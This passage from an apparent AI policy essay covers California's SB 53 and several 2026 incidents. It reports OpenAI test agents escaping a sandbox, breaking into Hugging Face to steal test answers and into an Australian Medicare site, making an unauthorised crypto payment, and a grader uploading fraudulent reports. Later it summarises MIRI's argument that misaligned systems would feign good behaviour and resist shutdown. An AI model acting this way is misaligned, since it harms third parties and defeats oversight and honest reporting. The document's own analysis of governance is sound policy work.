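SB 53's first big test came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, on a system that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other notes, and that 700 joined the attack.

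On August 10 a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, so only the rule about deception could have applied. The public learned what had happened from the victim, from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, and they could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May.

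Nobody outside the government and the companies knows how many reports the state has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary by January 1, 2027. If the office applies the threshold as it did in August, the summary could list few or no incidents for a year in which OpenAI alone published 19.

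California has done more to enforce the law against OpenAI than to publish what it learns. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a subpoena served on September 29. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Prosecutors as well as readers can therefore use a company's published claims, but a company that expects to defend each sentence in court will probably write more vaguely.

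### Eighty-three days from a break-in to an email

The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Australian case, which show where the delays occurred. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

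| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw in the website | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
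| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on August 12, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning forward by 26 days and a 15-day rule by 14. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, when the agent's actions were in OpenAI's records but no one had noticed them. A law could shorten that delay only by requiring companies to monitor their agents more closely.

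The email then waited about 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that its model had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The same delays would have mattered much more if the agent had got into the records.

This was one of 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another, on June 26, an agent made a payment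 from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

The incidents led OpenAI to change its practice. It says it has stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, strengthened its security and improved its automated grading. It also now looks for misbehaviour in all of its training and testing traffic, which should shorten the delay in detecting it, something no reporting deadline would have done. In the most recent case on its list, on October 6, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI published the case within ten days, which suggests that the monitoring may be working.

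Australia plans to change its law in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. However, the formal recommendation is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The government has not published the findings behind its 18 recommendations, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address the causes of the delay.

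### When companies choose what to report

OpenAI did not publish everything it knew. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming. The company had known about the edits for weeks before researchers documented them and Reuters reported them in early September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Even if it was, repeated incidents are useful evidence, because one escaped agent could be a fluke but several in two months suggest a fault in how the company trains or confines its models.

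According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. The EU therefore learned of an incident that fell outside California's definition, which is some evidence that the European rules cover more incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time or what officials did with it.

On September 16, less than two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what it will disclose and how, along with six new cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report problems internally. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI, which wrote it, can change it. OpenAI also cannot disclose incidents it never detects.

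### Does disclosure take the place of action?

Several critics think SB 53 requires companies to disclose the wrong thing. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this "disclosure of intentions", because companies describe their plans but don't have to show that they work. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

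The law may also reward vague promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because the promise was specific. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess risks as appropriate", the group would have had no grounds for that accusation. Legislators could prevent this by listing the questions that every framework must answer, such as which results would stop a release, but they would need to update the list regularly.

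A weak law can also give politicians an answer to demands for a stronger one. After the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local asked Governor Gavin Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. The office pointed to SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, particularly as he was running for Congress at the time, but SB 53 did not cover the attack.

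Defenders reply that lawmakers will write better rules once they have better evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, called this approach "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy, and they want the state to get fuller information on serious incidents. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market position. It prefers disclosure to pre-release approval because legislators can then respond to demonstrated risks while companies stay free to experiment.

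Events in 2026 partly support this. Australia began planning a regulator within months of learning about one minor break-in. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). An expert quoted in the article suspected that tougher rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the incidents changed the positions of people whom predictions had not persuaded.

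But that evidence came from Hugging Face, which detected the attack on itself, from the researchers who documented the wiki edits, and from accounts that OpenAI chose to publish. None of it came from the reports SB 53 requires. SB 53 would be more useful to California if the legislature widened the definition of an incident and gave an agency the staff and power to investigate what companies report. Until then, the state will depend largely on voluntary disclosure, which companies can cut back when it starts to drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

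## Should many jurisdictions experiment, or should one set the rule?

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic argument for letting American states set their own rules. He wrote that a state could act as a laboratory and try something new "without risk to the rest of the country". He was dissenting from the court's decision to strike down an Oklahoma law that made it illegal to sell ice without a licence.

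His argument depends on four conditions. States must have different rules, they must measure the results in the same way, the effects of a rule must stay mostly inside the state that made it, and legislators elsewhere must copy what worked. A minimum wage roughly meets the first three conditions, and economists often compare jobs in neighbouring counties on either side of a state line. AI safety law meets them poorly. A company that releases a model under one state's lenient rules can sell it in the other forty-nine the same day, and a safeguard that California makes a company build will usually protect people in Texas too.

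### Why would any state go first?

Like the countries Gans describes, a state can let others run the trial and then copy the result. Susan Rose-Ackerman made this objection in 1980, and *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) develops it.

Suppose a trial costs a state 0.3 and has an even chance of producing a rule worth 1 to each state that adopts it. A state on its own should run the trial, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps the state only if its own succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25 percent, so the expected benefit falls to 0.25, which is less than the cost, and the state waits. The two states together lose by the delay, because the second trial's expected benefit to both of them is 0.5, which is more than it costs.

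In Steven Callander and Bård Harstad's model, states may design trials that their neighbours won't want to copy, even if that means choosing a rule that suits them less well. If Indiana picks a version that Ohio dislikes, Ohio has less reason to wait for Indiana's results and more reason to run its own trial.

Their remedy is for the central government to impose one state's rule on every state, but only after the trials. Expecting this, states compete to have their own rule chosen, which can lead to more trials and to designs with wider appeal. Imposing the winning rule does some harm, since a state may have to give up a rule that suited it better. All the benefit comes from the competition beforehand, so it would be lost if the government stepped in before the states had tried anything.

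The model fits AI law only in part. It predicts that the laws of states acting alone will become more different, but those in California, New York and Illinois have grown more alike. One likely reason is that AI companies, rather than the states, bear most of the cost of these experiments, and the companies want every state to use the same text.

### Do states copy what works?

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. They estimated which kinds of similarity between states best predicted that a state would pass a law that others had already passed.

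The table gives their estimates for the 2010s. The last column, derived from them, compares a law that has clearly caught on among similar states with one that is no more common there than elsewhere.

| States that have already adopted the law | Estimate | Odds of adoption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Same party in full control of the government | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Similar presidential vote | 0.48 | 1.6 |
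| Nearby | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Similar population and economy | 0.20 | 1.2 |

A state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year would have about a 9 percent chance if the law had spread among states controlled by the same party. In the 1970s, nearness mattered about as much as it does now (0.36), but similar voting hardly mattered (0.10).

The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the harm this can do. From 2014, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90 percent. Democratic states mostly accepted and many Republican states did not, although the Republican states had more residents who would have benefited. When Congress created Medicaid in the 1960s, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined.

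Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim warn that most of these patterns do not prove causation, since states under the same party may have voters who want the same things. But when they added surveys of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, the estimate for party control barely changed. They also found that after one party took full control of a state, the state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt the kind of law that party favours.

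The researchers could not observe how well most of the laws worked, so they could not test directly whether success helps a law spread. They did compare effective and ineffective policies within a smaller group that economists had evaluated, and found that party now helps predict which states adopt each kind. A state that copies its political allies will sometimes adopt a good law, but it would probably have adopted a bad one from them too.

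The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois look similar, and Democrats controlled the whole government in each state when it passed its law. Illinois copied California's text before California had published its first summary of incident reports, so nobody could yet know how well the law worked.

### Trials that flatter the policy

A central government can organise the experiments itself, which settles who goes first. China has done this on a large scale. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 trials that began between 1980 and 2020. A ministry typically tries a policy in a few places, sometimes in several rounds, and then decides whether to extend it nationwide. About 54 percent of the trials led to a national policy.

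The commission that guides many of these trials wants representative test sites, but in 81 percent of the trials the sites were richer on average than the places left out. This is partly because local leaders who took part in a successful trial were more likely to win promotion, and those with the most to gain joined more trials. Favouritism also contributed, because ministers assigned more trials to provinces where they had once worked.

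Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5 percent more on the policy area being tested. Other places made no such effort when the policy went national. The trials therefore showed how a policy worked in a rich county with an ambitious leader and extra spending.

Officials in Beijing did not fully allow for local windfalls when they judged policy trials. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied counties that received a windfall from land sales during a trial. The windfalls they used depended on local terrain and national interest rates, so they were unrelated to the policy's quality. The government was still more likely to adopt policies that it had tested in counties with windfalls. When these policies took effect nationwide, places that resembled the test sites gained more than places that didn't.

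American states seem less prone to the bias in the choice of test sites, since DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that larger or richer states introduce more new laws. The extra effort people make during a trial is harder to avoid. If the leading AI companies knew that Congress would judge outside audits by their results in Illinois, they would have a strong reason to send their best staff to the auditors for a year or two. Congress might then adopt a system that worked only during the trial.

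### One rule for every bank

A single rule avoids the problems of comparison, but its mistakes affect every jurisdiction that follows it. Roberta Romano, who wants financial laws made in a crisis to expire, makes this argument about banks. In 1988 an international committee of central bankers and supervisors agreed on the first Basel accord, which set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano 2019) gives the amounts that applied before the 2008 crisis.

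| What a bank did with $1,000 | Capital it had to hold |
|---|---|
| Lent it to a business | $80 |
| Lent it to a home buyer | $40 |
| Bought highly rated securities backed by home loans | $16 |

A bank could hold $2,500 of the securities with the $40 of capital required for one ordinary mortgage. Banks in many countries bought them, and when American house prices fell, the banks all tried to sell at once. Romano notes that banks held more of these securities on average than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, and that the rules gave only banks a special reason to buy them. She thinks a crisis that might have stayed largely American became global partly because the rules were the same everywhere. The rules were also hard to correct, because any change needed agreement among many countries.

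She grants that banks tend to imitate each other anyway, and that some uniform rules are fairly harmless. A flat limit on how much a bank may borrow, for example, does not push every bank towards the same investment. Uniform AI rules can differ in the same way. If every country excused a model from further checks once it had passed one named test, every developer would prepare its models for that test, and every country would miss the same problems. A worldwide duty to report incidents could also be badly designed, but it would give companies much less reason to build their models alike.

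Romano would keep the Basel rules but allow exceptions. In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposes that a country wanting to depart from the rules should submit its plan to other countries' regulators. They would monitor the effects of any departure they approved, and withdraw permission if it made a global crisis more likely. Regulators could then compare the effects of different rules, but they would need to spot a growing risk in time, which they failed to do before 2008.

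The usual reply is that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Houston, Lin and Ma, in *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows*, found strong evidence that banks shifted money to countries with fewer regulations, and warned of a possible "race to the bottom". *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (2015), which covers 82 foreign countries from 2003 to 2013, found that American banks were more likely to enter countries with looser rules on capital and disclosure. But Houston and colleagues also found that lighter regulation attracted much more money when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so banks were not simply looking for the worst-governed places.

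Whether AI companies can escape in the same way depends on what a rule applies to. New York's law covers models that people use in New York, so a company that moved to Texas would still have to follow it unless it gave up its New York customers. A rule about where companies may train models is easier to avoid, because a company can rent a data centre elsewhere.

### The American dispute over state AI laws

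In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Supporters had tried to save the moratorium with a deal that cut it to five years and added exemptions. When the deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it.

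President Trump then issued an executive order, on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the plan relied on judges agreeing or states backing down. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. The draft Senate bill that would put a duty of care on AI companies would also override them. By early December 2026 Congress had not generally pre-empted state AI laws. California's law was in force, and those of New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January.

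Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have been hard to undo. Congress passes few laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023), so it would be unlikely to repeal a ban on state rules or to replace them with a federal rule. The country could then spend years with neither state nor federal rules. They add that Congress had never displaced nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how Congress itself would regulate that technology. If one state's law turns out to be harmful, Congress can still override just that law.

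The two lawyers admit that a divided Congress will find it hard to correct state laws one at a time, so a harmful state law could also last for years. But the state that passed the law can revise or repeal it. Colorado, for example, delayed and then revised its own act. Under the moratorium, states would have had to wait for Congress to lift it or for the ten years to run out.

Winter and Bullock also agree with their opponents that uniform federal rules would be better in principle, partly because most states lack the staff and security to handle confidential reports about advanced models. They want Congress to replace state laws with federal ones on the same subject in a single bill. That would keep some rule in place throughout, although Congress could still replace a strong state law with a weak federal one.

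The best case for pre-emption starts from the fact that an AI model is a national product. Suppose each state required its own reports and audits, and complying with each state's rules took ten staff costing $300,000 each a year. Complying in all fifty states would cost a developer $150 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion but 30 percent for one with $500 million. Varied rules could therefore leave fewer companies to try different approaches to AI. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock called this burden almost purely hypothetical, and it is still small where states copy each other's text.

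Advocates of pre-emption also object that one large state can set the rule for everyone. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and a company that changes how it tests models to satisfy California will rarely keep a second method for Ohio. Voters in Ohio then live with the results of a law made by people they cannot vote out, which is a defect by Popper's standard. A federal law would fix this, but it would also make any mistake harder to compare with an alternative.

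American law on car pollution offers a compromise. Since 1977 states have been able to choose between the federal standards and California's stricter ones, but they may not write a third set. Manufacturers face two rules at most, and regulators can still compare them. But the arrangement depends on the federal government's continued consent, and in 2025 Congress and the president revoked California's permission for several of its standards.

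### Can three similar laws teach anything?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions and differ mainly in their deadlines, which offices receive reports and whether they require an outside audit. These similarities limit what we can learn by comparing the laws, but a bigger obstacle is that all three cover the same few companies. If the audits required by Illinois improve safety at Anthropic or OpenAI, people in California benefit just as much, so nobody can measure the effect by comparing the two states. It would show up only as a change over time, after 2028, when much else about AI will have changed too.

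The states can still learn something about their own offices. From January 2027, a company will have to report the same serious incident to New York sooner than to California. Officials could compare the two reports to see whether the shorter deadline produces a useful early warning or a mostly blank form. They could also see whether New York's financial regulator or California's emergency office makes better use of the reports. The two offices would have to agree to share this information, because much of it is confidential, and the comparison would be possible only if some incidents were reported to both.

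A legislature could learn which duties work by varying them between companies. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier suggests writing randomised trials into AI laws, so that some developers follow one testing procedure and others another. With so few frontier developers, such trials would take a long time to produce clear results. Suppose six companies take part, three under each procedure. Even if the procedures are equally good, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three companies under the new one will have the three best results. A less lopsided outcome would prove very little, and the worst harms would probably be too rare to appear during the trial. The method is better suited to frequent events, such as a company's safeguards failing when outside experts attack them.

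Kevin Frazier also proposes a sunrise clause, which would delay enforcement until the responsible agency has the staff and money to do its job. This would help an experiment, because otherwise a state could impose a sensible duty, hire nobody to enforce it, and conclude that the duty doesn't work. But opponents could then block the law for good by refusing to fund the agency.

### Regulatory sandboxes

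A regulator can run a small trial without waiting for other states. In a regulatory sandbox, a company offers a new product to a limited number of people for a limited time while officials watch, usually with some relief from the normal rules. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares this to an amber light. A regulator should stop a product if wrongly allowing it would do far more harm than wrongly blocking it, and should let it through if the reverse is true. If neither mistake would be far worse than the other, the regulator should wait and monitor. A sandbox keeps more products in this middle group, because wrongly allowing a product does much less harm when only 500 people can use it.

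Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox, for financial companies, in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied to the first two rounds. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering than comparable companies outside, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They think investors learned more about the companies and worried less about regulation. Some investors may also have treated admission as the regulator's endorsement, which would help a company whether or not its product was good.

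There is much less evidence that the regulator learned anything. The authority's 2017 review reported how many companies had tested products, found investors and gone on to a full launch, but far less about which rules the tests had shown to be wrong. The sandbox could also mislead officials in the way the Chinese trials did, since the authority chose the companies and gave each a member of staff to help. A product that is safe under those conditions may not be safe when an ordinary company sells it without help.

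The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus postponed the original deadline of August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it must still pay for any harm it does to others. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Spain started early by choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, and that December it published 16 guides to complying with the Act that drew on the pilot. Other countries can use the guides to learn how companies can meet the Act's duties, but not whether those duties prevent harm.

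Utah has done more to connect its sandbox to legislation. In 2024 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can reduce penalties for a company testing a product or give the company time to fix a violation. The office studied mental health chatbots first and signed an agreement with a company that makes one for teenagers. In March 2025 the state passed a law requiring these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limiting what companies may do with users' data. The law came too soon after the agreement to rest on results from the trial. The office had probably learned more from talking to companies and therapists, which it could have done without a sandbox.

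A later trial in Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That should catch a fault that affects one patient in 50, but the doctors would have only about a 5 percent chance of seeing a dangerous mistake that happens once in 5,000 renewals. To find such rare mistakes, Utah would have to keep collecting reports from patients and pharmacists long after the doctors stopped checking.

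Sandboxes suit products like this because officials can count the patients and end the trial. Kaivanto cautions that they have limits for general-purpose models, which people can use in many ways. A regulator might test such a model with a few hundred users, but it would learn little about uses that only a much larger public would think of.

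## What if the first mistake cannot be undone?

Sandboxes, lawsuits and incident reports all depend on people being able to find the cause of a mistake and change the rule afterward. People could not do that if the mistake killed everyone, or if they permanently lost control of their future to AI.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a disaster endurable if humanity could recover from it and terminal if it could not. Even a conventional world war counts as endurable. An existential risk is one that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve. He argues that trial and error is useless against such a risk because nobody could learn from the error. He adds that human institutions and instincts are a poor guide because they come from long experience of repeated disasters, such as earthquakes and epidemics.

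Before the first atomic test in 1945, American weapons scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 they predicted that a hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It reached 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists survived and could correct their theory. If they had been wrong about the atmosphere, there might have been no one left to correct the mistake. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks we may be lucky that the error was in the second calculation and not the first.

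The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, believes that AI developers are heading for a mistake of the terminal kind. MIRI's *The Problem* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies are building AI that pursues long-term goals persistently, because such AI is useful.
2. Developers can train a system to behave well, but they cannot reliably choose the goals it ends up with.
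3. A system with the wrong goals will tend to resist correction and shutdown, since either would stop it from achieving them.
4. While such a system is weaker than its developers, its best strategy is to behave well and wait.

Safe and dangerous systems would then both behave well in tests, so the tests would do little to tell them apart. Developers would need a safety method that works on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". The argument also undermines Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that each year without a disaster makes one less likely. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

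Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that there will be a first critical try, but he argued that people can learn something from the failures that come before it. Space probes have to work the first time, so engineers test parts and run simulations beforehand. How well such evidence carries over depends on what changes between the test and actual use. If AI improves gradually, researchers may have some years with systems about as capable as themselves, when they could catch misbehaviour and test remedies. MIRI fears that such remedies would only teach systems to hide the behaviour.

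The 90 percent figure is a judgement, and MIRI gives no calculation for it. But the objection to trial and error would still hold if the figure were much lower. If each new generation of models carried a 2 percent chance of a terminal disaster, humanity would have only about a 67 percent chance of getting through twenty generations.

### Bostrom's urn and the price of safety

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, devastation would become extremely likely at some level of technology, unless governments had become far better at policing individuals and restraining one another. He defines devastation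 as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

| How the world could be vulnerable | Bostrom's imagined example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | An atom bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack |
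| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack can wipe out | A world authority able to restrain states |
| Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15 to 20 degrees | A world authority able to make every state do its part |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

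For the easy bomb, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so a government might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

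He thinks the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting, but he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He also concedes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Creating a world government to prevent an irreversible mistake could therefore be an irreversible mistake itself.

Toner calls this probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. When people ask her for an alternative, she replies that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She objects that many people in AI safety focus on remedies for black balls without seeming to care how bad those remedies would be if no black balls exist. She also suspects that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, meaning their harm depends on how society handles them, and that treating them all as black would be a mistake.

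An example with invented numbers shows how much her second point matters. Suppose universal surveillance would prevent a black-ball disaster half the time, but has a 10 percent chance of producing a permanent tyranny half as bad as the disaster. Surveillance is then worth building only if the chance of a black ball is above 10 percent. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as his hypothesis is probable. But he considers that probability an open question, so they could accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about surveillance.

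A reply to Bostrom, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, doubts that surveillance would help even if a black ball were certain. A state that watches everyone doesn't need to prevent pandemics to stay in power, and might even start one. Vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the danger from pandemics without giving anyone that power, but they wouldn't protect against the bomb Bostrom imagines people building at home.

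### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

Many mistakes are less extreme than these but still do permanent damage before anyone can prove the harm. In 1921 a General Motors engineer found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five men died after working on the additive at a New Jersey refinery. The manufacturer suspended sales the following May, when the US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed.

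A committee of experts then spent about seven months on the question and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use might prove harmful and asked the government to keep studying the matter. Instead, for about forty years, scientists paid by the companies that made and sold the additive did most of the research. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

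The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers needed to meet limits on other pollutants. When EPA also ordered cuts to protect people's health, makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol harmed anyone. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA only had to show a significant risk of harm. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because food companies stopped using lead solder in cans. Leaded petrol remained legal for American road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

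Croy observed that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen the harm from leaded fuel. Somebody had foreseen it by 1925, but the first cuts in lead still took almost fifty years. The fuel was fairly easy to replace, but many people exposed as children were permanently harmed because lead damages the developing brain.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for proof can cause this kind of delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies both told governments to wait for better science while helping to spread doubt about existing science. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

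AI companies also influence what evidence exists. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because a court might read the document. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

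Stephen Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may build. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States one.

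People who ask for proof are not always stalling. The fears about recombinant DNA were mostly unfounded, and it took experiments to show that. The fifteen measures would probably have helped with leaded petrol, because the evidence was in people's blood but too few independent scientists were looking for it. They would help much less with a danger whose first sign is the catastrophe itself. METR already doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

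### When a model's release is final

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such models are only months behind the best ones. Developers sometimes take months to learn what their own models have done. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its model's January break-in, and in that time another developer could have released an open-weight model of similar ability.

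Having many independent developers normally helps, because each can learn from the others' mistakes, but it can be dangerous when a decision can't be undone. Bostrom points out that if enough people can each take an unwise step on their own, somebody probably will. If ten developers each had a 5 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous model and publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent.

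However, Toner supports open models because anyone can use, test and study them without asking permission. Outsiders with the parameters can look inside a model and retrain it, which a company's ordinary customers cannot do. When four teams searched a model for a hidden goal, only the team without the parameters failed. Outsiders can also keep repeating experiments on an open model, whereas they lose access to a hosted model if the company withdraws it.

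For most models these benefits probably outweigh the danger, because similar models are already public. The hard cases are the few that can do something no open model could do before. The "friction" that Toner wants for them might be a waiting period of some months, during which the developer would offer the model through its own service and give the parameters only to selected researchers. If each month had a 20 percent chance of exposing a dangerous flaw, a six-month wait would catch it 74 percent of the time. But if a rival published a similar model during those six months, the wait would have gained only whatever repairs people made in the meantime.

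### Who could undo a ban on superintelligence?

MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be safe. Before the halt, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the necessary hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and deciding who can order a shutdown. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says this would preserve the option of stopping later. Supporters of a halt make a similar argument, that people can still build superintelligence after waiting but may be unable to stop it once it is built.

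A pause can close off some later choices. If it delays a cure that AI would have found, some patients will die before the cure arrives. If chips keep improving during the halt, developers might afterwards jump to models far beyond any they had tested. Gans found that when people learn about a technology mainly by using it, a government learns little from banning it, even if the technology could not be withdrawn after release. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* supports the off switch but calls a halt "expensive and risky".

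The most developed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, 2026, three weeks after publishing a summary with the same title. Some parts of the act would be much easier to undo than others.

| Part of the bill | Who could undo it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Congress and the president, through a new law | The summary names none |
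| Pause on advanced AI | A new federal department, by setting up safety rules and reviews | None about safety; the rules and reviews only have to exist |
| Approval before a model's public release | The same department, model by model | Whatever its rules require |
| Destruction of superintelligent systems | Nobody, though a developer might be able to train a similar system | None would help |

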